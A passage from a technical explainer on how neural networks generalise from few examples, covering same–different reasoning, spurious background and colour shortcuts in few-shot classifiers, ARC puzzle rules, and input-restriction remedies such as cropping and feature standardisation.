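- Transforming both the training data and the test word leaves the score unchanged, so *L*(*τ*(*D*), *τ*(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*).

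It follows that *L*(*D*, *τ*(*w*)) = *L*(*τ*(*D*), *τ*(*w*)) = *L*(*D*, *w*). The learner gives YY and YZ the same score.

Whether the second condition holds depends on how the letters are encoded. In a one-hot encoding, each position has 26 inputs, one for each letter. The input for the letter present is 1 and the rest are 0. During training, the second-position inputs for Y and Z are always 0, so the gradients for their weights are also 0 and the examples never affect them. The scores for YY and YZ can differ only because the two sets of weights started from different random values. Over many random starts, the two words get the same distribution of scores, however many hidden layers the network has.

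The argument is similar to the one about rotation invariance, but an L1 penalty does not help here, because swapping two inputs leaves the sum of absolute weights unchanged. The learner therefore still treats Y and Z alike. The result also covers penalties on squared weights, stochastic gradient descent (which uses a random part of the data at each step) and Adam, a popular variant of it.

A distributed encoding represents each letter by a pattern over several inputs. The new letters Y and Z then share inputs with the training letters, so training affects the weights they use. In experiments by Brugiapaglia and colleagues, networks with one-hot inputs could not extend the rule to new letters, while networks with distributed inputs partly succeeded. Pixels are also a distributed encoding, since a new shape covers pixels that earlier shapes covered. The one-hot result therefore does not show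 that networks that receive pictures cannot learn same–different rules.

Some network designs avoid the problem even with separate symbols. Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues prove in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (2023) that fully connected networks fail on unseen symbols however much data they train on. They also prove that a wide transformer, which compares the items in its input with one another, can succeed if it trains on enough examples with enough different symbols. In their experiments, even very basic tasks needed a great many examples. They cut that number about tenfold by adding one adjustable number to each of the transformer's comparison units, which made identical symbols easier to detect.

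Yet *MLPs Learn In-Context on Regression and Classification Tasks* (2024) reports a fully connected network that learned to tell same from different on new symbols. The network trained on half of a set of symbols and was almost perfect on the other half once the full set had more than about 4,096 symbols. The encoding probably explains the conflict, because the impossibility proof relies on the learner treating all unseen symbols alike.

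### Same and different in pictures

Experiments with pictures at first suggested that convolutional networks could not learn sameness. *Not-So-CLEVR* (Kim, Ricci and Serre, 2018) trained nine such networks on 23 visual puzzles, with a million training images per puzzle. The networks did consistently worse on puzzles about identical shapes than on puzzles about spatial relations, such as whether one shape is between two others.

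The researchers then used one set of images for two tasks, to rule out differences between the images as an explanation. Each image contained two small patterns of black and white squares. Networks learned almost at once to tell whether the patterns lay side by side or one above the other. Telling whether they were identical was much harder. When the images were more than 60 pixels wide, over half of the training runs were still at chance accuracy after 20 million images.

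Kim and colleagues suspected that the networks were learning "subtraction templates", filters that subtract one region of the picture from another. Such a filter detects identical patterns only if they lie in two particular places, so a larger picture requires more filters. Making the patterns larger did not visibly hurt performance, as expected if this explanation is right. The difficulty disappeared when the researchers fed each pattern into its own copy of a convolutional network, which in effect provides the locations of the two objects.

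According to Nautilus' *Same or Different?*, Funke and Borowski raised accuracy above 90% in 2020 with a 50-layer network, but they did not test it on other kinds of pictures. In 2021, Puebla and Bowers found that even drawing outlines two pixels thick instead of one could reduce accuracy from near-perfect to barely above chance. Puebla thought it very unlikely that convolutional networks alone would solve the problem, while Funke warned against concluding that they cannot.

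Newer results support Funke's caution. Gupta, Rane and colleagues (2025), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Can (Meta-)Learn the Same-Different Relation*, trained the small networks from the 2018 study on ten types of shape. With ordinary training, the networks mostly stayed at chance, even on new pictures of the same types. The researchers then used the same images for meta-learning, splitting them into small tasks, each with a support set of four to ten images and a query set of three. A copy of the network takes a training step on the support set, and the original weights then move in the direction that improves the copy's answers on the query set.

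After this training, a network with six convolutional layers was almost perfect on all ten types. When the researchers left one type out of training and tested on it, accuracy was about 95% or higher for seven types, but lower for arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the method favours abstract features because details of the support images rarely help with the query images.

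Even plain fully connected networks can succeed if their hidden layers change enough during training. Tong and Pehlevan (2025), in *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks*, show how four hidden units can compare two symbols, each encoded as a list of *d* random numbers. Let *s* be the sum of the numbers in the first list and *t* the sum for the second. The network computes

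|*s* + *t*| − *ρ* × |*s* − *t*|.

For identical symbols the second term is zero, so the score is positive. For different symbols the score is negative with probability (2/*π*) × arctan *ρ*, which is 94% for *ρ* = 10. The calculation does not depend on any particular symbol, so it works for new symbols.

Whether training finds a solution of this kind depends on a setting called richness, which controls how far the hidden weights move from their starting values. For rich training, Tong and Pehlevan derive an approximate accuracy on new symbols of

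½ + ½Φ(√(2(*k*² − *k*)/(13(*π* − 2)))),

where *k* is the number of training symbols (at least three) and Φ is the normal probability used earlier. This gives about 91% for three symbols and 97% for five, and simulations agreed closely. Five symbols form only 25 ordered pairs, so this is a few-shot task in the sense used here, although the network trains on the same pairs over and over. The length of the lists makes no difference. When the hidden weights barely move, which the researchers call lazy training, the number of symbols needed can grow with the square of *d*.

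Rich training also helped on the black-and-white patterns from the 2018 study and on Tetris-like shapes that an earlier fully connected network had failed on. On photographs, where "same" meant the same kind of object, the richest setting did worst, possibly because the network overfitted the limited training images. Still, the early failures now seem to result more from particular training methods than from a fixed limit of these networks.

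Large pre-trained models can infer some relations from two examples. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues showed models two pictures with the same made-up name, each containing, for example, a small object, a large one and another small one. One answer option repeated the size pattern with new objects, and the other reused the old objects in a different pattern. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro picked the repeated pattern every time. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini did so in only 32% of trials, or 83% when prompted to reason step by step. Slight random variation in the objects' colours and sizes made several open models choose the pattern less often. All these models had trained on huge amounts of other data, so their success doesn't show what a network can learn from one puzzle alone.

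### Rules or trends

Barak and Loewenstein interpret their results as abstract reasoning without memorisation. The networks were not trained on any earlier puzzles that they could have memorised, and they do much better than chance on most rules. They also handle rules that the relation module does not describe exactly. Accuracy was 53% when size grew in equal steps, 54% when it grew exponentially, and 52% when it grew like a square root.

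A network that only follows trends would produce the same results, because all three rules make size increase from image to image. The two explanations predict different results for a rule without a trend. When the relevant property alternated between two values, the 2024 model's accuracy was 24%, which is chance. A person would find "large, small, large, small, large" at least as easy as a steady increase, and the rule is just as short. The 2022 model had a loss and predictor better suited to alternation, but its 71% accuracy on shapes is not far above what familiarity alone would give, and the advantage disappeared with four distractors.

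The answer options also make trends more useful. With six levels of size and a rise of one level per image, the correct option always has the largest objects, so a network can pick it without knowing how large the next step should be. This shortcut is less reliable in puzzles about number, where the count can go up to nine and a sequence from one to five can have wrong options with seven, eight or nine objects. That may explain why accuracy on number was the lowest of the four properties when there were no distractors, though Barak and Loewenstein attribute this to untrained networks encoding number poorly. Testing size and colour puzzles with wrong options that go past the correct value would help to separate the two explanations.

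The evidence so far suggests that these networks rely on trends in features supplied by random filters. Training strengthens any feature that changes along the sequence, including distractors, and the network succeeds when the relevant property has the strongest trend. In 2020, Barak and colleagues wrote that they measured whether the network chose the right image, not whether it had learned the true rule.

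Following trends from five examples is still useful for tasks that only require the network to detect a change. In 2022, Barak and Loewenstein applied the one-step method to security videos, comparing each frame with the five before it, and the frames in which a walking crowd began to run stood out. They also used the method to detect unusual sounds against background noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.96 for the loudest sounds and 0.67 for the faintest, not much worse than systems with extensive training.

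Practice on many puzzles improved the 2024 networks too, but mostly on the property they practised. After 1,000 number puzzles without distractors, accuracy on number rose from 50% to 84%, while accuracy on other properties fell. When size and number both varied, the networks could not improve on both, even if the two kinds of puzzle alternated in short blocks. They improved on both only when the researchers held the competing property at one fixed value throughout. The networks therefore carried over mainly a tendency to respond to one feature, which helps only if the next puzzle is about the same feature.

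## Pre-trained networks given a few examples

The networks in the last section mostly had only five images to learn from. Pre-training on other data could help in two ways. The network learns features such as wings or corners beforehand, so it only needs the examples to pick out the relevant one. Pre-training can also teach the network to prefer the features people usually care about. But the network also learns irrelevant features. A network that can recognise a bird can usually recognise a tree branch, and if every bird in the support set sits on a branch, both features fit the examples equally well.

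### Breaking a link between support and query

Ordinary few-shot tests mostly miss this problem because they draw the support and query images at random from the same collection. If birds often sit on branches in the support images, they often do in the query images too, so a classifier that looks for branches scores well. *Benchmarking Spurious Bias in Few-Shot Image Classifiers* (Zheng, Ye and Zhang, 2024) introduced a test called FewSTAB that deliberately breaks such links.

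An image-captioning network describes every picture in the collection, and a program extracts the nouns and adjectives as attributes, such as "branch", "green" or "table". For each task, FewSTAB draws five classes and pairs each with a different attribute that only some of its images have. If it pairs vases with "blue" and bowls with "green", all the vases in the support set are blue and all the bowls are green. For the query set, FewSTAB looks for vases that are not blue but have an attribute paired with another class, such as green vases, which a classifier will mislabel if it has learned that green means bowl. Among these, it picks the images with the fewest other common attributes, so that the classifier cannot use a different shortcut.

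To score a classifier, Zheng and colleagues calculate its accuracy on each of the five classes in a task, keep the lowest, and average these lowest values over 3,000 tasks. If *a*(*t*, *c*) is the accuracy on class *c* in task *t*, and there are *T* tasks, the worst-class accuracy is

(1/*T*) × Σₜ min[*a*(*t*, 1), …, *a*(*t*, 5)].

Worst-class accuracy can detect a shortcut that works for four classes and fails on the fifth, which an average could miss. But noise alone makes the lowest of five scores fall below their average. With 15 query images per class, random guessing gives an average accuracy of 20% and a worst-class accuracy of about 9%. Zheng and colleagues therefore compare each worst-class score with the worst-class accuracy on tasks drawn at random.

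They tested ten few-shot methods, all using a 12-layer convolutional network trained on other classes from the same collection. Every method scored lower on the FewSTAB tasks than on random ones. With five support images per class, the methods' average score on miniImageNet, a general photograph collection, fell from 44% to 29%. The table gives the average drop in percentage points for all three collections.

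| Collection | One example per class | Five examples per class |
|---|---|---|
| miniImageNet (general) | 7 | 15 |
| tieredImageNet (general, larger) | 12 | 26 |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 9 | 15 |

The drop is larger with five examples than with one. A single picture of a bird on a branch links the class to the branch, but also to the grass, the sky and everything else in the picture. If five pictures have only the bird and the branch in common, the link to the branch is stronger. More examples weaken a chance correlation, but here they strengthen the link because they all share the spurious attribute. With one example, the scores also have less room to fall, because they average only 22% on random miniImageNet tasks.

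Zheng and colleagues built simpler versions of the test to see how much each part of it matters. Worst-class accuracy on miniImageNet fell by 5 points when the query images merely lacked their own class's attribute, and by 13 points when they also had another class's attribute. The larger drop is good evidence that the classifiers use the attributes, whereas the smaller one could simply mean that images without the usual attribute are harder to recognise.

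The test is less useful for choosing between methods. BOIL lost only 2 points on miniImageNet, but it had scored just 15% on random tasks, so its score had little room to fall. The ten methods also ranked in nearly the same order on both kinds of task, with rank correlations of at least 0.90. They all seem to share the weakness, and the generally better methods remain better when the link breaks.

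### Sounds over a changed background

FewSTAB cannot change only the attribute, because a green vase and a blue vase are different objects in different photographs. Changing one element at a time is easier with sound. For *SpurAudio* (2026), Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem mixed recordings of foreground events, such as coughs or barking dogs, with unrelated backgrounds, such as church bells or a vacuum cleaner. The backgrounds were 8 decibels quieter than the foregrounds, a difference typical of everyday noise. After checking the mixtures by ear, they kept about 16,000.

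In matched tasks, the support and query recordings of a class have the same kinds of background. In changed tasks, the backgrounds no longer indicate the class, and a query may have a background that accompanied a different class in the support set. Both kinds of task use the same foreground classes. The researchers report the fall in ordinary average accuracy, so their figures can't be compared directly with those from FewSTAB.

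The tests covered small networks trained on other sounds from the same collection and large pre-trained audio networks whose weights stayed fixed. For six of the methods, the table shows the drop in percentage points from matched to changed tasks with five examples per class.

| Method | ResNet-12 (small) | CLAP | AudioMAE | AST | Qwen2-Audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest prototype | 10.5 | 8.3 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 9.7 |
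| Baseline++ | 11.2 | 8.7 | 12.2 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
| Hela-VFA | 8.7 | 13.7 | 18.6 | 17.2 | 14.6 |
| BPA | 5.4 | 9.5 | 10.1 | 11.8 | 12.3 |
| BD-CSPN | 3.2 | 2.6 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 7.0 |
| Proto-LP | 3.2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 1.5 |

Large-scale pre-training made the classifiers much more accurate. On changed tasks, the nearest-prototype method was right 69% of the time with the small network and 87% with CLAP. But changing the backgrounds still raised CLAP's error rate from 5% on matched tasks to 13%, even though the large networks had trained on collections that cover the same kinds of sound.

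The nearest-prototype method shows how a background can mislead a classifier that already has good features. The network turns each recording into a list of numbers, and a class's prototype is the average of the lists for its support examples. A query gets the class of the nearest prototype. Suppose each list is the sum of a foreground part *f* and a background part *b*. If all the support coughs have bells behind them and all the support pigs have a siren, the prototypes are *f*(cough) + *b*(bells) and *f*(pig) + *b*(siren). A new cough over a siren is then at distance |*b*(siren) − *b*(bells)| from the cough prototype and |*f*(cough) − *f*(pig)| from the pig prototype. The method classifies it as a pig whenever the two backgrounds differ more than the two foregrounds.

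Additional support examples average out the differences between individual coughs but not the bells, which are in every example. This may be why the drop usually grew with the number of examples, as in FewSTAB. For the nearest-prototype method with the small network, the drop was 4 points with one example per class and over 10 with five. Louder backgrounds also made the drop larger.

Abu Ayoub and colleagues offer a different explanation. They measured how backgrounds affect the lists of numbers, treated as arrows in space, and concluded that a background mostly changes an arrow's length, not its direction. Methods that compare only directions should then be safer, but their own results give this little support. With the large networks, Baseline++, which compares only directions, lost about as much accuracy as the nearest-prototype method, which uses distances. Changes in length may still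 be part of the problem.

Proto-LP and BD-CSPN, which had the smallest drops, classify all the queries together. Proto-LP spreads labels between similar recordings, so coughs over different backgrounds can end up with the same label if they resemble one another. This works only when the network already groups recordings by foreground. With the small network, Proto-LP's drop was small, but its accuracy on changed tasks was only 58%, compared with 78% for the best method. Such methods also need a batch of new examples, so they don't suit someone with a single recording to classify. BPA also uses the whole batch, but it had some of the largest drops.

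In another experiment, the researchers removed the background from the queries but not from the support set. Accuracy was higher than on changed tasks but lower than on matched ones, so the background had also been helping the classifiers get some answers right. One possible remedy is to remove the background from the support examples too. The next section covers the equivalent for pictures, which is cropping them to the foreground.

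### Misleading examples in a prompt

Language models can make similar mistakes with examples in a prompt. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes an early case from a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse than smaller ones. One winning task, hindsight neglect, asks whether a bet was worth taking. The right answer depends on the bet's expected value, the average of its possible results weighted by their probabilities. In all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins.

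Suppose someone has an 80% chance of winning $50 and a 20% chance of losing $100. The expected value is 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 = $20, so the bet is worth taking even if the person loses. If they do lose, a model that has learned the rule "a bet was worth taking if it won" will say that it wasn't. Every label in the prompt is correct, and the human checkers agreed with all the intended answers they examined, but the examples fit both the intended rule and an easier one. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that larger models did worse for this reason, since a model has to be good at learning from examples before they can mislead it. On several of the contest's tasks, the trend reversed in still larger models.

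In *In-context Learning in Presence of Spurious Correlations*, Harutyunyan, Darbinyan and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to learn from examples in its input, using the photographs of waterbirds and landbirds. Each training sequence contained up to 512 labelled photographs, far more than a few-shot prompt. At first the transformer did not use them, and its accuracy on the worst group was essentially the same with two examples as with 512. This was because every sequence posed the same task, so the transformer could store the answer in its weights. The researchers then shuffled the numbers that describe each photograph, differently for every sequence, which forced the transformer to use the examples.

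A transformer trained this way still used the background, and this was clearest after the researchers strengthened the background signal. To discourage this, they changed the training queries so that the background matched the label only in the labelled examples. The transformer then did as well as standard training methods, and sometimes better. However, it coped poorly with spurious features in new tasks unless it trained on many artificial tasks with different spurious features, and even then it was less reliable when the new data came from a different kind of source.

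This fits Hu and Ghelichi's explanation for tabular data, that a network learns to ignore features that did not help in earlier tasks. Pre-training does not teach a network to ignore an irrelevant feature that helped in the earlier tasks or never appeared in them.

### Grid puzzles and the rules behind the answers

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles that François Chollet published in 2019, is a common few-shot test for language models. Each puzzle typically shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. A grid has up to 30 × 30 cells in ten possible colours, and an answer counts only if every cell is right. Language models usually receive the grids as rows of digits, with one digit for each colour.

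*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that the best model scores over 96% on the original ARC puzzles. But you can't tell from an ordinary ARC score whether a model found the intended rule or a different one that happens to give the same grid.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to state their rule as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a simpler collection of 480 test grids about ideas such as "inside and outside" or "above and below", and compared the models with people from an earlier study. They sorted the rules by hand into three classes. Correct-intended rules fit the demonstrations and use the idea the puzzle-maker had in mind, correct-unintended rules fit the demonstrations in some other way, and incorrect rules do not fit them.

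In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the number that stands for their colour, and remove the first two. This rule fits every demonstration, so Beger and colleagues classed it as correct-unintended, but it gave the wrong answer for the new grid. The order of the colour numbers is an irrelevant feature, since the puzzle would be the same if red were 7 instead of 2.

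The table shows how many grids were correct and which rules accompanied the correct ones. The models received the puzzles as text, and some could write and run Python code.

| Solver | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 68.4% | 22.4% | 9.2% | 0% |
| o3 with Python | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with Python | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
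| Claude Sonnet 4 with Python | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| People | 73.0% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

OpenAI's o3 solved slightly more puzzles than people did, but 22% of its correct grids came with an unintended rule, compared with 3% of people's correct grids. The human figure is uncertain because nearly a fifth of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify, though excluding those raises the figure only to 3.9%.

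Beger and colleagues describe unintended rules as a mismatch with the ideas the puzzles were meant to test, not as wrong. However, combining the table with their figures for incorrect grids shows that o3, without Python, got the new grid right 97% of the time when it stated an intended rule and only 61% of the time when it stated an unintended one. Of its wrong grids, 48% came with a shortcut, meaning an unintended rule that fitted all the demonstrations.

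The rule a model states may not be the one it used. Beger and colleagues checked this by comparing the rules with the grids, and the two agreed in over 90% of cases. Classifying the rules also involves judgement. When four people sorted the same 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on about 85%. These disagreements are too small to explain the gap between o3 and people.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that people saw coloured pictures while the models received digits. A person looking at a picture cannot sort shapes by numeric colour code, and nobody has tested whether people would do so if they saw the digits. When the models received pictures, unintended rules were no longer the main problem. o3 produced only 5.6% of the grids correctly without Python and 29.2% with it. With Python, it stated the intended rule for 40% of the puzzles, so it often understood the puzzle but misread the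 picture or made a mistake in drawing the answer.

The digits probably matter because of pre-training. Digits represent quantities in most text, so a language model can already use their numerical order as a feature when it is given a puzzle. In a small follow-up test on the original ARC puzzles, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits with symbols such as "&" and "@". GPT-5.2's accuracy in two runs was 77% and 81% with digits, but 63% and 67% with symbols. They attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual digit format. The test does not show how often the model used numerical shortcuts, since unfamiliar symbols may also make the grids harder to read.

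### How wrong answers differ from the intended rule

Beger and colleagues relied on what models said about their rules. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, instead worked backwards from the wrong grids. They started with a short program that solves each ARC puzzle, had a language model change a few lines, and kept the changed program only if it exactly reproduced a particular wrong answer. This worked for about half the wrong answers, both from people and from two open models, Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-OSS-120B.

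The most common mistake was using the wrong property. In one puzzle, the solver should colour the odd shape red and the others blue. The odd shape is also the rightmost one in the first two of the three demonstrations. The program that reproduced the most frequent wrong answer colours the rightmost shape red, which fails on the third demonstration. Using the wrong property accounted for 45% of the reconstructed errors for people, 64% for Qwen3.5-27B and 62% for GPT-OSS-120B at its highest reasoning effort.

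The programs behind wrong answers also tended to be shorter than the correct ones. The method can remove lines but never adds any, which biases it towards short programs, so LeGris and colleagues ran it on correct answers for comparison. Relative to that baseline, the programs for GPT-OSS-120B's errors were 29% shorter at low reasoning effort and 19% shorter at high effort. More reasoning seems to reduce oversimplification but not eliminate it.

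Few of these programs fitted all the demonstrations. Among people's reconstructed errors, 21% came from a rule that fitted some of the demonstrations and 1.7% from a rule that fitted them all. For Qwen3.5-27B, the figures were 40% and 6.7%. Most reconstructed errors therefore came from a rule that the demonstrations contradicted, and careful checking could have caught them.

This seems to conflict with the finding that 48% of o3's wrong grids came with an unintended rule that fit every demonstration. The two studies used different models and puzzles, but the method probably matters too. LeGris and colleagues searched only for programs close to the correct one, and a rule about the order of colour codes needs a rather different program. Their search could easily miss the unusual rules that Beger and colleagues found, and it left about half the errors unexplained.

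### Ten new grids for each rule

A correct answer on a single new grid is weak evidence that a model found the intended rule, since o3's unintended rules gave the right answer more often than not. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) used a program to generate ConceptARC-100, a larger collection of 1,600 new puzzles, each with three demonstrations and ten test grids. They checked every puzzle by hand and corrected the 6% with inconsistent rules or ambiguous demonstrations.

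The tests covered only models with downloadable weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, solved 63.5% of the test grids. It solved at least one of a puzzle's ten grids for 93% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23%.

These figures fit the idea that models often find rules that work on only some grids, but they do not prove it. If the model always applied a puzzle's rule either perfectly or not at all, it would solve all ten grids or none, so both percentages would be about 63%. If it had the same 63.5% chance on every grid, it would solve all ten for only 1% of the puzzles. The actual result lies between these extremes. Occasional mistakes could produce much of it, since a model that applies the intended rule with a 10% chance of error on each grid gets all ten right only 35% of the time. To distinguish shortcuts from such mistakes, researchers would need the stated rules, or test grids that break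 a particular correlation, as FewSTAB does.

Mondorf and colleagues also trained two small networks from random weights on the demonstrations of all 1,600 puzzles. VARC solved 17.6% of the test grids and got all ten grids right for 2% of the puzzles. TRM solved 7.4% of the grids and got all ten right for 0.1% of the puzzles. Each network learned a separate list of numbers to represent each puzzle's rule, but shared its other weights across puzzles, so it had more to learn from than a network trained on one puzzle, such as CompressARC (see the section on regularisation).

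With 24 demonstrations per puzzle instead of three, VARC solved 77.4% of the same test grids, more than any of the pre-trained models did with three. It solved all ten test grids for 58% of the puzzles. The researchers had suspected that three demonstrations lead networks to partial rules or shortcuts, and this result is consistent with that. But VARC also got eight times as much practice with grids in general, because the total number of demonstrations rose from 4,800 to 38,400. Training on 24 demonstrations for an eighth of the puzzles would keep the total at 4,800 and help separate the two effects.

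### Using the same rule in several ways

Newer models get more ARC grids right, but they do not always apply a rule consistently. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models on the 400 original training puzzles. Besides solving each puzzle in the normal way, the models had to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from invalid ones, invent a new example, repair a faulty one, and work out an input from its output. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles in the normal way, but the five models passed all five extra tests on only 21% to 58% of the puzzles. On 50 new puzzles that the researchers made, they passed all five on 1% to 8%.

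Passing five tests is harder than passing one, and most of the models ran at a low reasoning setting. Shortcuts are easier to study in cases where a model wrote a program that solved all the known examples of a puzzle, but the model then failed another test. On the original puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's program in 21% of these cases. Those programs fitted every demonstration but differed from the official rule, so these errors may come from an unintended rule. In the other 79%, the answer contradicted the program, so the model had failed to apply a rule it had already written down.

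Of the invalid examples, the models had the most trouble rejecting wrong answers made by people, which often come from a related but unintended rule. On the new puzzles, the models accepted 47% to 71% of these answers as valid. Beger, Yi and Mitchell point out that some of them may follow from another rule that fits the demonstrations. When more than one rule fits, the few examples do not determine the answer, and a model can only guess which rule the puzzle-maker preferred.

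## Restricting what the network can see

When several rules fit a few examples, it helps to remove information that the intended rule does not need. Input restriction removes this information before it reaches the network, or between two parts of the network, so that the network can no longer compute some of the wrong rules. A penalty during training only makes those rules less likely.

### Fewer inputs, fewer rules

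With all four properties visible, 256 rules fit the eight cards. If the position is hidden, the other three properties define eight kinds of card. The table labels six of them and leaves two unlabelled, so 2² = 4 rules fit. If the colour is hidden too, shape and size define only four kinds. The table labels all four, so the only rule that fits is that triangles are A. The toy network then labels the ninth card correctly after its first step, with a score of 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1.

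Hiding the shape instead also leaves exactly one rule that fits the table, the two-out-of-three rule, because each combination of colour, size and position occurs once. A network that learns this rule will label all eight training cards correctly but mislabel every kind of card outside the table. Its training results will not show that the core feature is missing.

Someone therefore has to know which information to remove. An L1 penalty can select inputs using only the examples, but this works only if each input is meaningful on its own, which a single pixel is not. The methods below use knowledge from sources other than the examples.

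### Cropping to the object

Cropping each card to its figure and enlarging the figure to a standard size would remove position and size. The table contains all four combinations of shape and colour, so only the intended rule would then fit. Photographs are harder because a crop removes most of the background but still contains thousands of pixels.

Luo, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Rectifying the Shortcut Learning of Background for Few-Shot Learning*, measured the effect on part of miniImageNet. They hand-cropped 100 photographs from each of 27 training classes and 40 from each of 20 test classes, then trained two few-shot methods on the originals, the crops or an equal mixture. The cosine classifier is trained by ordinary classification of the training classes, and the prototypical network is trained on many small few-shot tasks. Both classify new images by comparing them with class prototypes.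 The table shows accuracy with five classes and five examples per class.

| Method | Training images | Tested on originals | Tested on crops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine classifier | Originals | 62.7% | 66.8% |
| Cosine classifier | Crops | 60.9% | 68.7% |
| Cosine classifier | Mixture | 62.9% | 69.0% |
| Prototypical network | Originals | 52.7% | 56.8% |
| Prototypical network | Crops | 53.3% | 61.2% |
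| Prototypical network | Mixture | 59.2% | 65.0% |

Cropping the images only in the test tasks raised accuracy by 4 points for both methods, without any change to the networks' weights. This suggests that the backgrounds had caused some of the networks' errors. However, cropping also enlarges the object in the picture, which may account for part of the gain.

Backgrounds usually help ordinary classifiers, which are tested on the classes they trained on. Luo and colleagues argue that few-shot tasks are different because the classes are new, so the links the network learned between backgrounds and classes no longer hold. A background can still help within a task if it accompanies the same class in the support and query sets, as it did in the matched sound recordings. In these photographs, backgrounds seem to have hurt more than they helped.

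Training only on crops made the cosine classifier less accurate on uncropped photographs, by 12 points for malamutes and 10 for golden retrievers. Luo and colleagues attribute this to the network never having seen small objects in complex scenes. Training on the mixture avoided the drop.

Cropping by hand takes too long for large collections, so the researchers developed a method called COSOC that finds the objects automatically. Before the main training, it works as follows:

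1. A network learns to recognise two altered views of the same photograph among thousands of views of others. This needs no information about where the objects are.
2. The program takes 30 random crops of each photograph, and the network turns each crop into a list of numbers.
3. Within each class, the program groups similar crops and discards any group that occurs in fewer than half of the photographs.
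4. Crops close to a remaining group count as likely objects. The closer the match, the more often training uses the crop instead of the whole photograph.

For a few-shot task, the program takes seven crops of each image and looks for content that all the support images of a class share. If **v**ₖₙ is the list of numbers for crop *n* of support image *k*, it searches for the list **ω** that maximises

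Σₖ maxₙ cos(**ω**, **v**ₖₙ),

where cos measures how similar two lists are in direction. It then removes the best-matching crop of each image and repeats the search. When it compares a query with the class, content that it found earlier counts more.

On the full miniImageNet collection, COSOC raised accuracy with five examples per class from 80.2% to 84.9%. Part of this gain comes from using several crops. When every version used the improved training and seven crops, averaging the crops gave 82.8%, searching for shared content gave 85.2%, and cropping by hand gave 87.4%.

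Instead of having a person mark the objects, COSOC assumes that the object is what most images of a class have in common. This works better than picking the most eye-catching region, which can be the wrong one, for example when a photo labelled "dog" also shows the man walking it. But if every bird in the support set sits on a branch, the images share the branch too. The FewSTAB tasks have this structure, so COSOC could keep the shortcut in them. Cropping also cannot remove an irrelevant colour from the object itself.

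### Adding outlines

Colour and texture are part of the object, so removing them means changing the image inside the crop. *LSFSL* (Padmanabhan, Gowda and colleagues, 2023) used a Sobel filter, which measures how sharply brightness changes between neighbouring pixels. The result looks like a line drawing and retains little of any uniform colour.

Two networks were trained together, one on colour photographs and one on the line drawings. Besides the usual classification losses, the training penalised differences between the networks' internal representations and between their predictions. Only the colour network was kept after pre-training. The restriction is therefore indirect, because the final network still sees colour but its training pushed it towards features that are also visible in line drawings.

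With five examples per class, accuracy on miniImageNet rose from 79.6% to 81.8%. A second test gave each class its own tint, at different stages of training and testing.

| Images with class tints | Ordinary training | With line drawings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79.6% | 81.8% |
| Query | 74.9% | 77.9% |
| Support | 68.8% | 79.2% |
| Pre-training | 66.0% | 66.3% |
| Pre-training and query | 50.5% | 58.5% |
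| Pre-training and support | 37.5% | 45.0% |

The test in the row for tinted support images is the closest to a few-shot shortcut, because the tint matches the label in the examples and is absent from the queries. The tint lowered the ordinary network's accuracy by 11 points and the other network's by less than 3. But when the pre-training images were also tinted, accuracy fell to 45% even with the line drawings. The colour network had learned from thousands of images that tint predicts the class, and the line drawings only partly offset this.

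Training on line drawings relies on outside knowledge that shape matters more than colour, which is usually true for the names of objects. If the card-maker's rule were "red is A", the same training would favour the wrong property. Line drawings also keep the outlines of branches and other background objects, so the network can still use those as shortcuts.

### Standardising the features of each puzzle

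Sometimes no fixed choice of what to remove suits every task. *Bongard-LOGO* (Nie, Yu and colleagues, 2020) presents 12,000 generated puzzles in the style of Bongard's. The size, orientation and position of a figure never matter, so a designer could safely remove them. But zigzag lines can be part of the rule in puzzles about free-form figures, while they are irrelevant in puzzles about basic shapes, where a trapezoid drawn in zigzags is still a trapezoid.

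Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas (2023), in *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems*, adjust the features separately for each puzzle. A network turns each of the twelve support images into a list of numbers. For each position in the list, they calculate the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* over the twelve images, then replace every value *f* by

(*f* − *μ*)/*σ*.

The same *μ* and *σ* are applied to the query. A feature that all twelve images share cannot separate the two sides, and subtracting the mean removes the shared part.

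Suppose a puzzle contrasts people reading a laptop with people doing something else with one. One feature responds to laptops and has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 1 across images, regardless of the label. Another responds to reading and is 0.6 on one side of the puzzle and 0.4 on the other. This difference of 0.2 is only a fifth of the laptop feature's standard deviation. Standardising both features raises the difference to 2, while the laptop feature's standard deviation stays at 1.

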